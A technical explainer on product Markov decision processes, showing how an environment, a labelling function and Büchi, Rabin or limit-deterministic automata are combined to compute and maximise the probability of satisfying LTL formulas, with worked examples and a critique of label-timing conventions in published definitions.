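# Product MDPs: how an environment, a labelling function and an automaton are combined to compute and maximise the probability of satisfying a temporal formula

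## Decision processes, temporal formulas and automata on infinite sequences

A product Markov decision process, or product MDP, combines a model of an environment, in which an action can have several outcomes with fixed probabilities, with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks progress on a task. The task is given as a formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about how things unfold over time. In formal verification, people use product MDPs to compute the probability that a program or protocol meets its specification. In planning, robotics and reinforcement learning, they use them to find the course of action most likely to accomplish a task.

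The construction exists because many tasks depend on history. Suppose a robot must reach zone a on a floor without touching zone b first. Two robots can be in the same state in zone a even though one has completed the task and the other has failed it by crossing b on the way. Standard planning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible) score single states or transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) notes that the classical reward function is Markovian, which means that it ignores everything before the present step. A penalty for entering b would separate the two robots, but it would also punish a robot that enters b after reaching a, which the task permits. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) starts from the same limitation.

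"End up in a forever" raises a different problem. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for every step in a and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, a common way to keep infinite sums finite. A robot that spends its first ten steps in a and then leaves for good fails the task but collects about 6.5, nearly twice the roughly 3.5 collected by a robot that succeeds by arriving at the eleventh step and never leaving.

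Better hand-designed rewards might fix either case, but Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, warns that reward functions for such high-level objectives are hard to specify and that careless design can lead to undesirable behaviour. The usual remedy is to enlarge the state. According to *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), Bacchus and colleagues compiled temporal-logic descriptions of history-dependent rewards into extra state variables. An automaton serves the same purpose, because its state and the environment's state together contain all the history that the task needs.

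### Decision processes, policies and traces

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial state and transition probabilities, where P(s,a,s') is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. Each state s has a set of available actions, and for each available action a, the probabilities P(s,a,s') sum to 1 over all s'. A labelled MDP also has a finite set of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "in zone a", and a labelling function L, which maps each state to the set of propositions that hold there.

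Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) use exactly this form in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Conventions elsewhere differ only in minor formal details. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, attach labels to state-action pairs, which is slightly more general. Etessami, in *Analysis of Probabilistic Processes and Automata Theory*, separates the states where the successor is random from those where a controller chooses it.

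The running example has four states and the propositions a and b. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty label, where neither proposition holds.

| State | Label | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | ∅ | go | s1 (0.6), s2 (0.3), s3 (0.1) |
| s0 | ∅ | try | s1 (0.8), s3 (0.2) |
| s1 | {a} | stay | s1 (1) |
| s2 | {b} | stay | s2 (1) |
| s3 | ∅ | stay | s3 (1) |

The initial state is s0, the only state with a real choice of action. "Try" is more likely than "go" to reach a, but "go" is better when the goal is to reach either a or b, since it has only a 0.1 probability of reaching neither.

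A path is an infinite sequence of states s0 s1 s2 ... in which, at every step, some available action leads to the next state with positive probability. (In this notation the numbers count steps; in the table they are names.) The trace of the path is its sequence of labels L(s0) L(s1) L(s2) ..., the definition that *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) gives. The example has only three paths, one for each place where the process can end up, and their traces are

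- ∅ {a} {a} {a} ..., which ends in s1,
- ∅ {b} {b} {b} ..., which ends in s2,
- ∅ ∅ ∅ ∅ ..., which ends in s3.

A policy determines how actions are chosen in an MDP. In general, it maps each history, the finite sequence of states and actions so far, to a probability distribution over the currently available actions. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) defines it this way, with the time step as an additional input. Policies are also called "strategies" or "schedulers". A policy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it always assigns probability 1 to a single action; otherwise it is randomised. Finite-memory policies lie between memoryless and fully general ones. A finite-memory policy stores one of finitely many values, updates it after each step and chooses its action based only on the current state and the stored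 value.

A corridor with a room at each end shows why memory matters, which the running example cannot do because s0 occurs only once on any path. The left room has label a and leads back to the corridor. The right room has label b and no exit. The task is to visit both. A memoryless deterministic policy turns the same way every time, so it always fails. A memoryless policy that turns left with probability p < 1 succeeds exactly when its first turn is left, so its probability of success is p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. A policy with one bit of memory, which records whether a has occurred, goes left once and then right, and succeeds with probability 1. In a product MDP, the automaton's state provides this kind of memory, and the translation from the formula to the automaton determines what it records.

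Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with random transitions and no choices. Each formula then has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that the trace satisfies it. The planning problem is to find a policy that maximises this probability for a given formula.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing properties of infinite traces. Pnueli introduced it in 1977 to check programs that never terminate, with operators derived from Prior's logic of tenses (Prakash, 2025, *History-Deterministic Parity Automata*). Its formulas are built from atomic propositions using "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators X (next), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always).

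Let w be a trace with letters w[0], w[1], w[2] and so on, where each letter is a set of propositions, and let w_k be the part of the trace that begins at position k. The meaning of a formula then follows from its structure:

- w satisfies a proposition p if p belongs to w[0];
- "not", "and" and "or" have their ordinary meaning;
- w satisfies X φ if w_1 satisfies φ;
- w satisfies φ U ψ if there is some k such that w_k satisfies ψ and, for every j smaller than k, w_j satisfies φ;
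- w satisfies F φ if w_k satisfies φ for some k;
- w satisfies G φ if w_k satisfies φ for every k.

F φ abbreviates true U φ, and G φ abbreviates not F not φ, so Bozkurt and colleagues list only next and until as basic temporal operators.

Much of the logic's expressive power comes from nesting temporal operators, and the order of nesting matters. The formula GF a holds when a occurs infinitely often, meaning that for every position, a holds there or at a later position. FG a is stronger and requires a to hold at every step from some position onward. A trace that alternates between {a} and ∅ satisfies GF a but not FG a.

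The examples mainly use two formulas. The first, (not b) U a, is the task of reaching a without touching b first. It is satisfied when a holds at some step and b holds at no earlier step. The formula does not restrict b afterwards, and it is still satisfied if a and b first hold at the same step.

The second formula is FG a or FG b, which Bozkurt and colleagues also use as their example. It means that from some step on a holds forever, or from some step on b holds forever. This differs from FG (a or b), which a trace could also satisfy by switching between the two zones forever.

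In the running example, the trace that ends in s1 satisfies both formulas, the trace that ends in s2 satisfies only the second, and the trace that ends in s3 satisfies neither. The first formula, (not b) U a, therefore has satisfaction probability 0.6 under "go" and 0.8 under "try". The second, FG a or FG b, has probability 0.9 under "go", because the traces ending in s1 and s2 both satisfy it, and 0.8 under "try". The best action is "try" for the first formula and "go" for the second, even though the environment is the same. A policy that picks "go" with probability p satisfies the first formula with probability 0.8 − 0.2p and the second with probability 0.8 + 0.1p, so randomising does not improve on the best action.

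If a trace satisfies (not b) U a, some finite prefix already establishes this, because later letters cannot change the result. But no finite prefix determines whether FG a holds, because the rest of the trace may be {a} forever or ∅ forever. Ordinary finite automata suffice for tasks defined on finite traces. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* works in that setting, where every formula of the finite-trace version of LTL compiles into a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton accepts or rejects a trace according to the state it ends in, so this acceptance condition doesn't apply to infinite traces, which have no last state.

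### Büchi automata

Büchi proposed a different acceptance rule in 1962, in work on the decidability of a logical theory of the natural numbers. A Büchi automaton has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q0, a transition function δ and a set B of accepting states. It reads a trace letter by letter, and when it reads σ in state q, it may move to any state in the set δ(q,σ). A run on a trace is an infinite sequence of states that begins in q0 and follows δ. The run is accepting if it visits B infinitely often. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace is accepting, and it recognises a formula if it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

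A common variant marks transitions instead of states as accepting, and requires a run to take accepting transitions infinitely often. Weinhuber and colleagues use it, and Wilke (2016) acknowledges in a footnote to *ω-Automata* that it would have been the better choice throughout that survey. Where acceptance is marked affects the size of automata, but automata of either kind can be translated into the other.

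The standard translation turns any LTL formula of length n into an equivalent Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states. However, some Büchi automata recognise properties that no LTL formula can express.

An automaton is deterministic if it has at most one possible move for each state and letter. If it always has exactly one, each trace produces exactly one run. The formula (not b) U a has a deterministic Büchi automaton with three states: "waiting", "done" and "failed".

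- From "waiting", a letter that contains a leads to "done".
- A letter that contains b but not a leads from "waiting" to "failed".
- The empty letter leaves the automaton in "waiting".
- "Done" and "failed" are permanent, and "done" is the only accepting state.

On the trace ∅ {a} {a} ... the run moves from "waiting" to "done" at the second letter and stays there, so it visits an accepting state infinitely often. On ∅ ∅ ∅ ... the run never leaves "waiting", so the automaton rejects the trace.

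FG a has an even smaller automaton, but it is nondeterministic. It has two states, p0 and p1, and only p1 is accepting. In p0 the automaton can stay on any letter, or move to p1 on a letter that contains a. In p1 it stays on any letter that contains a, and the run ends at the first letter that doesn't. An accepting run has to move to p1 and remain there, which is possible exactly when a holds at every step from that move on.

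On the trace {a} ∅ {a} {a} {a} ..., a run that moves to p1 on the first letter breaks off on the second. A run that waits until the third letter to move is accepting, so the automaton accepts the trace. The right moment to move depends on letters that have not yet arrived. The definition of acceptance requires only that an accepting run exists, and it gives no way to find one as the trace unfolds.

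### Why FG a has no deterministic Büchi automaton

The subset construction removes nondeterminism from any automaton on finite words by tracking all the states the automaton could currently be in. Some Büchi automata, however, have no deterministic Büchi equivalent. Etessami, Prakash and Wilke all illustrate this with the property FG a or a version of it in other letters, such as "b occurs only finitely often".

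Suppose some deterministic Büchi automaton D recognised FG a, and feed it the trace {a} {a} {a} .... The trace satisfies the formula, so D visits an accepting state after some number n1 of letters. Now change the trace after those n1 letters: insert a single ∅ and continue with {a} forever. The new trace still satisfies FG a. Because D is deterministic, its run on the first n1 letters is the same as before, including the visit to an accepting state, and after the ∅ it must reach an accepting state again, say after n2 further letters {a}. Insert another ∅ there, and continue in the same way. The limit is the trace

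{a}^n1 ∅ {a}^n2 ∅ {a}^n3 ∅ ...

on which D visits an accepting state in every block. D therefore accepts it. But a fails infinitely often on this trace, so FG a is false there, and D does not recognise the formula after all.

The argument uses determinism only once, to ensure that the run on each new trace extends the run on the old one. The two-state automaton above is nondeterministic, so its runs need not extend one another in this way. Each time ∅ is inserted, the accepting run changes to one that stays in p0 longer, and in the limit the run never moves to p1.

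Wilke reaches the same conclusion by a counting argument about co-Büchi automata, which accept a trace if some run on it visits states outside a permitted set only finitely often. Suppose such an automaton with n states recognised "a fails infinitely often". It would accept the trace that repeats n letters {a} followed by one ∅. The accepting run eventually stays in permitted states. From then on, it passes through n + 1 positions while reading each block of n letters {a}, so some state occurs twice. Repeating the loop between the two occurrences forever gives an accepting run on a trace that ends in {a} forever, a contradiction. Making the non-accepting states of a deterministic Büchi automaton for FG a the permitted ones would turn it into a co-Büchi automaton for "a fails infinitely often".

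This matters for MDPs because a deterministic automaton is convenient to combine with an environment. It has one run per trace, and that run can be followed without knowing the future. A deterministic Büchi automaton can express "reach a without touching b first" but not "eventually stay in a forever", although such stabilisation is an ordinary requirement for a controller.

### Two ways around the obstacle

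One way is to keep determinism and enrich the acceptance condition. For FG a, let the automaton have two states, "yes" and "no", which record whether the last letter contained a. The automaton is deterministic, and the trace satisfies FG a exactly when "no" occurs only finitely often. Büchi acceptance can demand that a state recur but cannot demand that it stop recurring. Two conditions in wide use can do both:

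- **Rabin acceptance** uses a list of pairs (C, D) of sets of states. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits C only finitely often and D infinitely often. For FG a the single pair with C = {no} and D = {yes} is enough.
- **Parity acceptance** gives each state a number. A run is accepting if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. For FG a, "no" gets 1 and "yes" gets 2. Büchi acceptance is the special case in which accepting states have number 0 and all others 1.

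The formula FG a or FG b shows why a Rabin condition is a list of pairs. A deterministic automaton with four states can remember the last letter, which is ∅, {a}, {b} or {a,b}. One pair requires that ∅ and {b} eventually stop occurring, which expresses FG a, and a second pair does the same for FG b with ∅ and {a}. A run is accepting if it satisfies either pair.

Deterministic Rabin and parity automata recognise every language that nondeterministic Büchi automata do. McNaughton gave the first conversion in 1966, and Safra later found one with the best possible worst-case size. Safra's construction can turn a Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton with roughly n^n states. Since n may already be exponential in the length of the formula, the deterministic automaton can be doubly exponential in that length.

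The other way is to keep the Büchi condition and allow limited nondeterminism, an approach with roots in the first work on the subject. In *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, Vardi (1985) modelled such programs as Markov chains with additional states where a policy picks the successor, which amounts to an MDP. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, Vardi and Wolper (1986) replaced a formula with an automaton that accepts the same computations, and extended this method to probabilistic programs. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) proved that "almost" deterministic Büchi automata are as expressive as nondeterministic ones and need only 2^O(n) states to match a nondeterministic automaton with n states. They also proved that checking whether a program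 satisfies its formula with probability 1 under every policy is complete for doubly exponential time.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata descend from these automata. Their remaining choice is when and where to jump into a deterministic part, and in a product MDP the policy makes that choice. Only some automata are suitable, because resolving the choices of an arbitrary nondeterministic automaton may require information about the future, which is not available to a policy. In the worst case, translating LTL to a suitable automaton is still doubly exponential, as it is for deterministic automata. Weinhuber and colleagues report that the advantage in practice is enormous and that all state-of-the-art systems use this approach.

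## Building the product: how labels drive the automaton

A product MDP is simplest when the automaton is deterministic, because the automaton then has exactly one possible move on each label and the policy only has to choose actions in the environment. Let the environment have states S, actions A, transition probabilities P and labelling function L. Let the automaton have states Q, initial state q0 and accepting states B, and let δ(q,σ) be the one state to which it moves from q when it reads the label σ. The product has the following parts:

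- The states are all pairs (s,q) of an environment state and an automaton state.
- The initial state is (s0,q0).
- The actions available in (s,q) are those available in s.
- Under action a, the probability of moving from (s,q) to (s',q') is P(s,a,s') if q' = δ(q,L(s)), and 0 otherwise.
- A pair (s,q) is accepting if q belongs to B.

Bozkurt and colleagues use this definition, with extra actions for automata that can jump. The product is itself an MDP. For a given pair and action, only one automaton state can come next, so the possible next pairs have the same probabilities as the possible next environment states, and these sum to 1. An automaton with no move for some label would break this, since every transition out of the affected pair would have probability 0. The usual fix is to add one non-accepting state that the automaton can't leave and send all the missing moves there.

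One step of the product runs in this order:

1. The policy looks at (s,q) and picks an action a.
2. The environment moves to a state s' with probability P(s,a,s').
3. The automaton reads the label L(s).
4. The automaton moves to δ(q,L(s)), which together with s' makes up the new pair.

Apart from any randomness in the policy, only the second item involves chance. The automaton does not affect how the environment responds to an action, though the policy may choose different actions in the same environment state for different automaton states. The automaton's moves also do not depend on the exact values of P, so the product in *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has the same form for MDPs whose transition probabilities are given only as intervals.

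### Which label the automaton reads

In the steps above, the automaton reads the label of the state that the environment is leaving. If a path visits the states x0, x1, x2, ..., where x0 is the initial state, then after t steps the automaton has read L(x0) up to L(x(t−1)) but has not yet read the label of the current state, x(t). *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024), which trains one policy for many formulas, uses the same timing.

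In other papers, the automaton reads the label of the state that the environment enters. The condition on the next automaton state becomes q' = δ(q,L(s')), so the automaton has already read the current state's label when the policy chooses the next action.

This second convention needs a different initial state. The environment's first move enters x1, so the first label the automaton reads during a move is L(x1). To include L(x0), the product has to start in (s0, δ(q0,L(s0))). *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and Ciesinski, 2009) and *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) both use this initial state. Baier and colleagues also allow the environment's initial state to be random, so the automaton's starting state can vary with it.

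Some definitions combine the second convention with the initial state of the first. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026), the automaton reads L(s') but the product starts in (s0,q0). *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening) gives an earlier definition of the same form. Taken literally, these products never use L(x0). The automaton reads L(x1) L(x2) L(x3) ..., so for a formula φ the product gives the probability of X φ instead of φ.

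Skipping the first label makes no difference in the running example, because s0 has the empty label, which leaves the automaton for (not b) U a in "waiting". But if s0 had the label {b}, every trace would violate the formula at its first position, while a product that skipped this label would still give "try" a probability of 0.8. If s0 had the label {a}, every trace would satisfy the formula at once, and the product would again give 0.8. The error doesn't affect the result for FG a or FG b, since no single label affects whether a trace satisfies them. It also has no effect when δ(q0,L(s0)) = q0, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

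Leaving out the initial state's label can also be a deliberate choice. Research on reward machines, which are automata that output a reward at each move, often treats labels as events during a step. In *Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (2021), a history with k transitions has k labels, and the initial state contributes none. This is consistent if the task is defined over those k labels, but it causes a mismatch if the formula is about a trace that begins with L(x0).

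With the right initial states, the two conventions are equivalent. If q0 q1 q2 ... is the automaton's run on the trace, then after t steps the product is in (x_t, q_t) under the first convention and in (x_t, q_(t+1)) under the second. The runs differ only by a shift of one step, so they visit accepting states infinitely often under both conventions or under neither. The earlier reading gives the policy no extra information, because q_(t+1) = δ(q_t, L(x_t)) is determined by x_t and q_t, which are already the policy's inputs under the first convention.

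The same calculation maps each reachable pair of the first product to a reachable pair of the second, and every reachable pair of the second comes from at least one pair of the first. Different pairs can map to the same one, so the second product never has more reachable pairs than the first and often has fewer.

### The product for "reach a without touching b"

The formula (not b) U a has the three-state automaton from the previous section, with states "waiting", "done" and "failed". The environment has four states, so the product has twelve pairs. The table follows the transitions from the initial pair, which is (s0, waiting) under both conventions.

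| Pair | Action | Next pair if the automaton reads L(s) | Next pair if it reads L(s') |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s0, waiting) | go | (s1, waiting) 0.6; (s2, waiting) 0.3; (s3, waiting) 0.1 | (s1, done) 0.6; (s2, failed) 0.3; (s3, waiting) 0.1 |
| (s0, waiting) | try | (s1, waiting) 0.8; (s3, waiting) 0.2 | (s1, done) 0.8; (s3, waiting) 0.2 |
| (s1, waiting) | stay | (s1, done) 1 | not reachable |
| (s2, waiting) | stay | (s2, failed) 1 | not reachable |
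| (s1, done) | stay | (s1, done) 1 | (s1, done) 1 |
| (s2, failed) | stay | (s2, failed) 1 | (s2, failed) 1 |
| (s3, waiting) | stay | (s3, waiting) 1 | (s3, waiting) 1 |

Six of the twelve pairs are reachable when the automaton reads L(s), and four when it reads L(s'). The two additional pairs, (s1, waiting) and (s2, waiting), are reachable with L(s) because the environment arrives at a labelled state one step before the automaton reads its label.

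The only reachable accepting pair is (s1, done), and the product never leaves it, so the acceptance probability is the probability of reaching that pair. Under "try" it is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 ends in (s3, waiting), where the automaton stays in the waiting state forever and never accepts. Under "go" it is 0.6, with 0.3 ending in (s2, failed) and 0.1 in (s3, waiting). The values 0.8 and 0.6 are the satisfaction probabilities found in the previous section by inspecting the three possible traces.

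So far the automaton state adds little, because the environment's final state already determines whether the task succeeded. That changes if s2 gets a second action, "leave", which always leads to s1. A policy that picks "go", and then "leave" whenever it lands in s2, reaches s1 with probability 0.9. In the product, this probability splits into 0.6 for (s1, done) and 0.3 for (s1, failed), so only the automaton state distinguishes the runs that completed the task from those that reached b first.

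### Labels on actions and transitions

State labels cannot express every task. Suppose "try" uses up a spare battery and the task forbids this. Both actions start from s0 and can lead to s1 or s3, so no labelling of the four states can show which action the policy took.

Weinhuber and colleagues attach labels L(s,a) to state-action pairs, which solves this problem. For example, a proposition c, meaning "uses the battery", can label (s0, try) but not (s0, go). The formula G not c then rules out "try". Ordinary state labels are the special case in which L(s,a) is the same for every action available in s. Taking action a in state s moves the automaton from q to δ(q,L(s,a)), and the product starts in (s0,q0).

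Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, label whole transitions instead of states. Their L(s,a,s') can distinguish two outcomes of the same action, or two ways of arriving in the same state. The product again starts in (s0,q0), which skips no label because states have none and the trace begins with the first transition. Transition labels can also reproduce both conventions for state labels. Setting L(s,a,s') = L(s) gives the full trace of state labels, while L(s,a,s') = L(s') gives the same trace without its first letter.

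One can convert transition labels back to state labels, but this adds states. The conversion makes a copy of each environment state for every label with which the process can enter it, and gives the copy that label. The automaton then starts in q0 and reads each state's label when the process enters that state. This is correct for a task about transitions, but it would omit the initial state's label in a task about states.

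Hahn et al. and Weinhuber et al. both mark acceptance on transitions, so a transition in their products is accepting if the corresponding automaton transition is.

### Why the product preserves probabilities

A result computed on the product is useful only if it also holds in the environment. When the automaton is deterministic, the result carries over because the paths of the product and the environment match one to one. The proof below uses the first convention, in which the automaton reads L(s).

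An environment path x0 x1 x2 ... determines a single run of the automaton, which starts in q0 and follows q_(t+1) = δ(q_t,L(x_t)), because δ always gives exactly one state. The sequence (x0,q0) (x1,q1) (x2,q2) ... is a path of the product, because each of its steps has the same positive probability as the corresponding step in the environment. No other product path visits the same environment states in the same order, since it would have to start in the same pair and follow the same rule. Conversely, deleting the automaton states from a product path leaves an environment path. The paths of the environment and the product therefore correspond one to one.

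The probabilities match as well. Let π be any policy for the environment, with or without memory. As Baier and colleagues point out, a policy on the product can mimic it by ignoring the automaton states and choosing whatever π would choose. Consider a finite history x0 a0 x1 a1 ... xn. Its probability under π is a product of factors, two for each step:

- the probability that π chooses a_t after the history so far;
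- the transition probability P(x_t, a_t, x_(t+1)).

The counterpart of this history in the product has the same factors, so the two histories are equally likely. The action probabilities match because the policy mimics π, and the transition probabilities match because the product takes them from the environment. Probabilities of finite histories determine the probabilities of sets of infinite paths, so if a set of environment paths has a probability, the set of their counterparts has the same one. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, states this result for Markov chains, where there are no actions to choose.

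A product path is accepting exactly when the automaton's run on the path's trace is accepting. Because the automaton is deterministic and recognises the formula, this happens exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. For π and its mimic, the probability of acceptance therefore equals the probability of satisfying the formula.

In an example from Katoen's lecture notes, the environment is Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin. The method sometimes has to loop back and toss again. The task is to begin with tails and end with a 1 or a 3, using at most five tails. The automaton has to count the tails because the simulation's states don't record how many have come up. In the product, the probability of reaching an accepting pair is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 5/16. This is 1/48 less than the 1/3 probability that a fair die shows 1 or 3, because some runs loop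 so often that they exceed the limit.

The match between paths depends on the automaton being deterministic. The two-state automaton for FG a is not, because in p0 it may either stay or move to p1 when it reads a label that contains a. Suppose the product is in (s1, p0) and the policy takes "stay". The environment remains in s1 with probability 1, but the automaton could then be in either state. Copying the environment's probability to every permitted pair would give (s1, p0) and (s1, p1) probability 1 each, which adds up to 2. Baier and colleagues restrict their product to deterministic automata for this reason. With suitable nondeterministic automata, the policy can instead choose the automaton's next state.

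### From a product policy to a policy for the environment

A memoryless policy on the product picks its action from the pair (s,q). The environment contains only s, so whoever runs the policy there has to keep track of q separately. Bozkurt and colleagues describe how to do this. For a deterministic automaton, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the stored automaton state to q0 at the start.
2. In environment state s with stored state q, take the action that the product policy prescribes for (s,q).
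3. When the environment has moved on from s, replace q with δ(q,L(s)) and return to the second step.

The result is a finite-memory policy for the environment. Its memory has at most one value per automaton state and changes only in response to labels. Paths match one-to-one in this direction too, so the satisfaction probability of the finite-memory policy equals the acceptance probability of the product policy. Bozkurt and colleagues state that a memoryless policy that is optimal on the product therefore yields a finite-memory policy that is optimal in the environment. Even policies that remember their entire history can't achieve a higher satisfaction probability.

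Reward machines allow the same translation. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses the machine's states as the memory, both for objectives that discount future rewards and for those that average them over time.

In the corridor from the previous section, room a is on the left, the dead-end room b is on the right, and the robot must visit both. A deterministic automaton for "F a and F b" can record which labels have occurred so far, with states "neither", "only a", "only b" and "both". A memoryless policy on the product goes left in (corridor, neither) and right in (corridor, only a). In the environment, the robot goes left first. When it leaves the left room, the automaton reads {a} and the stored state changes to "only a". The robot is back in the corridor, but the product state is now (corridor, only a), so the policy sends it right,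 which completes the task.

The controller that runs the policy must update the automaton state with the same timing as the product on which the policy was computed. Suppose a planner computes a policy on the product that reads L(s'), keeping only the reachable pairs. On entering the left room for the first time, that product is in (left room, only a). A controller that updates the automaton one step later would look up (left room, neither), for which the policy has no entry. A neural network would still return an action for that pair despite never having been trained on it, which could make the mistake harder to notice.

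Some finite-memory policies don't come from any memoryless policy on a given product. For example, a policy that alternates between two actions on each visit to a state depends on whether the number of visits is odd or even, which an automaton for (not b) U a doesn't record. This extra memory isn't needed to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

### Products with Rabin automata

Learning methods used products with deterministic Rabin automata before limit-deterministic Büchi automata became common. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) builds such a product for environments whose transition probabilities are initially unknown. The automaton reads L(s), the product starts in (s0,q0), and the actions are those of the environment. Only the acceptance condition differs from the definition at the start of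 this section. Each pair (C,D) of sets of automaton states becomes the pair (S × C, S × D) of sets of product states, and the Rabin condition applies to these as before.

The other example formula, FG a or FG b, has a four-state Rabin automaton that remembers the last label. Let it start as if the last label had been ∅. Its product with the running example has sixteen pairs, of which six are reachable when it reads L(s):

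- (s0, ∅), (s1, ∅), (s2, ∅) and (s3, ∅);
- (s1, {a}) and (s2, {b}).

Under "go", the product settles in (s1, {a}) with probability 0.6, satisfying the Rabin pair for FG a, and in (s2, {b}) with probability 0.3, satisfying the pair for FG b. The acceptance probability is therefore 0.9. Under "try", the product settles in (s1, {a}) with probability 0.8 and otherwise remains in (s3, ∅), which satisfies neither pair.

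The one-to-one match also holds for deterministic Rabin and parity automata, because its proof relies only on each trace having a single run, not on the Büchi condition. The drawback is that these automata can be large, and the size of the product grows in proportion to theirs.

### Size, and tracking the pair without building the product

The product has |S| × |Q| pairs. An environment with 10,000 states and an automaton with 20 states give 200,000 pairs, and each environment transition can appear up to 20 times. Often only some of these pairs are reachable. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* includes only the reachable pairs in the product from the start. A program can find them by starting at the initial pair and following transitions, without listing the others.

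Oh and colleagues split the task into smaller problems instead of solving the whole product at once. Each problem brings about one transition of the automaton. Their drone moves through a simulated building divided into floors, rooms and grid cells, and they solve each problem at the coarsest of these levels that its propositions allow. For example, a task about floors needs no planning over single cells, but one that mentions a particular landmark does. This was faster than planning without the hierarchy in over 95% of tasks. The method can't handle "eventually stay in a forever" because it uses deterministic Büchi automata.

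An agent that learns by acting doesn't need to construct the product. It stores the current automaton state, observes the label at each step and applies δ. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this "on-the-fly" tracking. It requires the automaton and the labels but no transition probabilities, because the environment supplies the next state. Jackermeier and Abate likewise never build the product explicitly in practice. The method also works when the environment has infinitely many states, such as positions in continuous space, so the pairs of environment and automaton states can't all be listed. It depends on correct labels, since one wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong state permanently.

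Hau and Abate apply the same idea inside a planner that simulates possible futures with a sampled model of the environment. After each simulated move, the planner reads the label of the new state and updates the automaton, so it computes product states only when it needs them. They write that this avoids any scalability issues from the added automaton state. It does avoid them in building and storing the product, but the policy still needs a good action for every pair of environment and automaton states it may encounter. An agent that learns a separate value for each pair may have up to |Q| times as much to learn.

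Tracking the automaton state also lets a program abandon attempts that can no longer succeed. Once the automaton for (not b) U a is in "failed", no continuation can satisfy the formula. Hau and Abate's planner then ends the simulated future and gives it the value 0, and the learning algorithm by Hasanbeig and colleagues ends the episode. Both papers apply this rule to "non-accepting sink components", which they define as sets of automaton states that are strongly connected (each state can reach every other), lack at least some of the required accepting states and don't belong to a larger strongly connected set.

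These conditions are too weak because they don't require that the component has no way out. Both papers describe the components as impossible to escape, so this requirement is evidently intended. Without it, "waiting" would qualify by itself, because it can reach itself, it is not accepting, and neither "done" nor "failed" leads back to it. A program that followed the definition exactly would give up on the running example in the initial state, before taking any action.

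## Epsilon-actions: letting the policy choose the automaton's jumps

The only choice a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) leaves open is when and where to jump into its deterministic part. The product turns each possible jump into an extra action, so the policy can make this choice.

The states of an LDBA fall into an initial component, where every run starts, and an accepting component. In the form used here:

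- every state has exactly one move on each label;
- no move leads out of the accepting component;
- all accepting states lie in the accepting component;
- jumps lead from the initial component to the accepting one and read no label.

An accepting run has to enter the accepting component, and from then on the labels alone determine how it continues. The general definition also permits nondeterminism inside the initial component, but Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) point out in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* that the translation described next produces none there.

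### From a formula to an LDBA

In *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, Sickert, Esparza and colleagues translate LTL formulas directly into LDBAs. They first rewrite each formula so that negation applies only to single propositions.

Each state in the initial component is the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For (not b) U a, this gives the automaton from the earlier sections. After an empty letter, the whole formula still has to hold ("waiting"). After a letter containing a, nothing remains to be satisfied ("done"). After a letter containing b but not a, the remaining formula is "false" ("failed"). Hasanbeig and colleagues use the example "a and X(FG a or FG b)". If the first letter contains a, the remaining formula is "FG a or FG b". Otherwise, it is "false".

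This bookkeeping is not enough for the formula FG a or FG b. After any letter, the remaining task is still the same formula, so the state never changes and provides no basis for accepting or rejecting. The difficulty comes from the subformulas that begin with G, which no finite prefix can confirm.

Such subformulas do have a helpful property. If G ψ holds at one position of a trace, it holds at every later position. As Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Probabilistic Model Checking*, explain, the set of G-subformulas that currently hold can therefore only grow, and because there are finitely many of them, it eventually stops growing. A jump represents a guess that certain G-subformulas hold from now on. In the remaining formula, the translation replaces the guessed G-subformulas by "true" and all the others by "false". The accepting component then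 checks two things:

1. that each guessed G-subformula really does hold;
2. that the simplified remaining formula holds.

A wrong guess never makes the automaton accept a trace it should reject. If the guess includes a G-subformula that doesn't hold, the first check fails. If it leaves out one that does hold, the second check only becomes harder to pass, because "not" never applies to a G-subformula.

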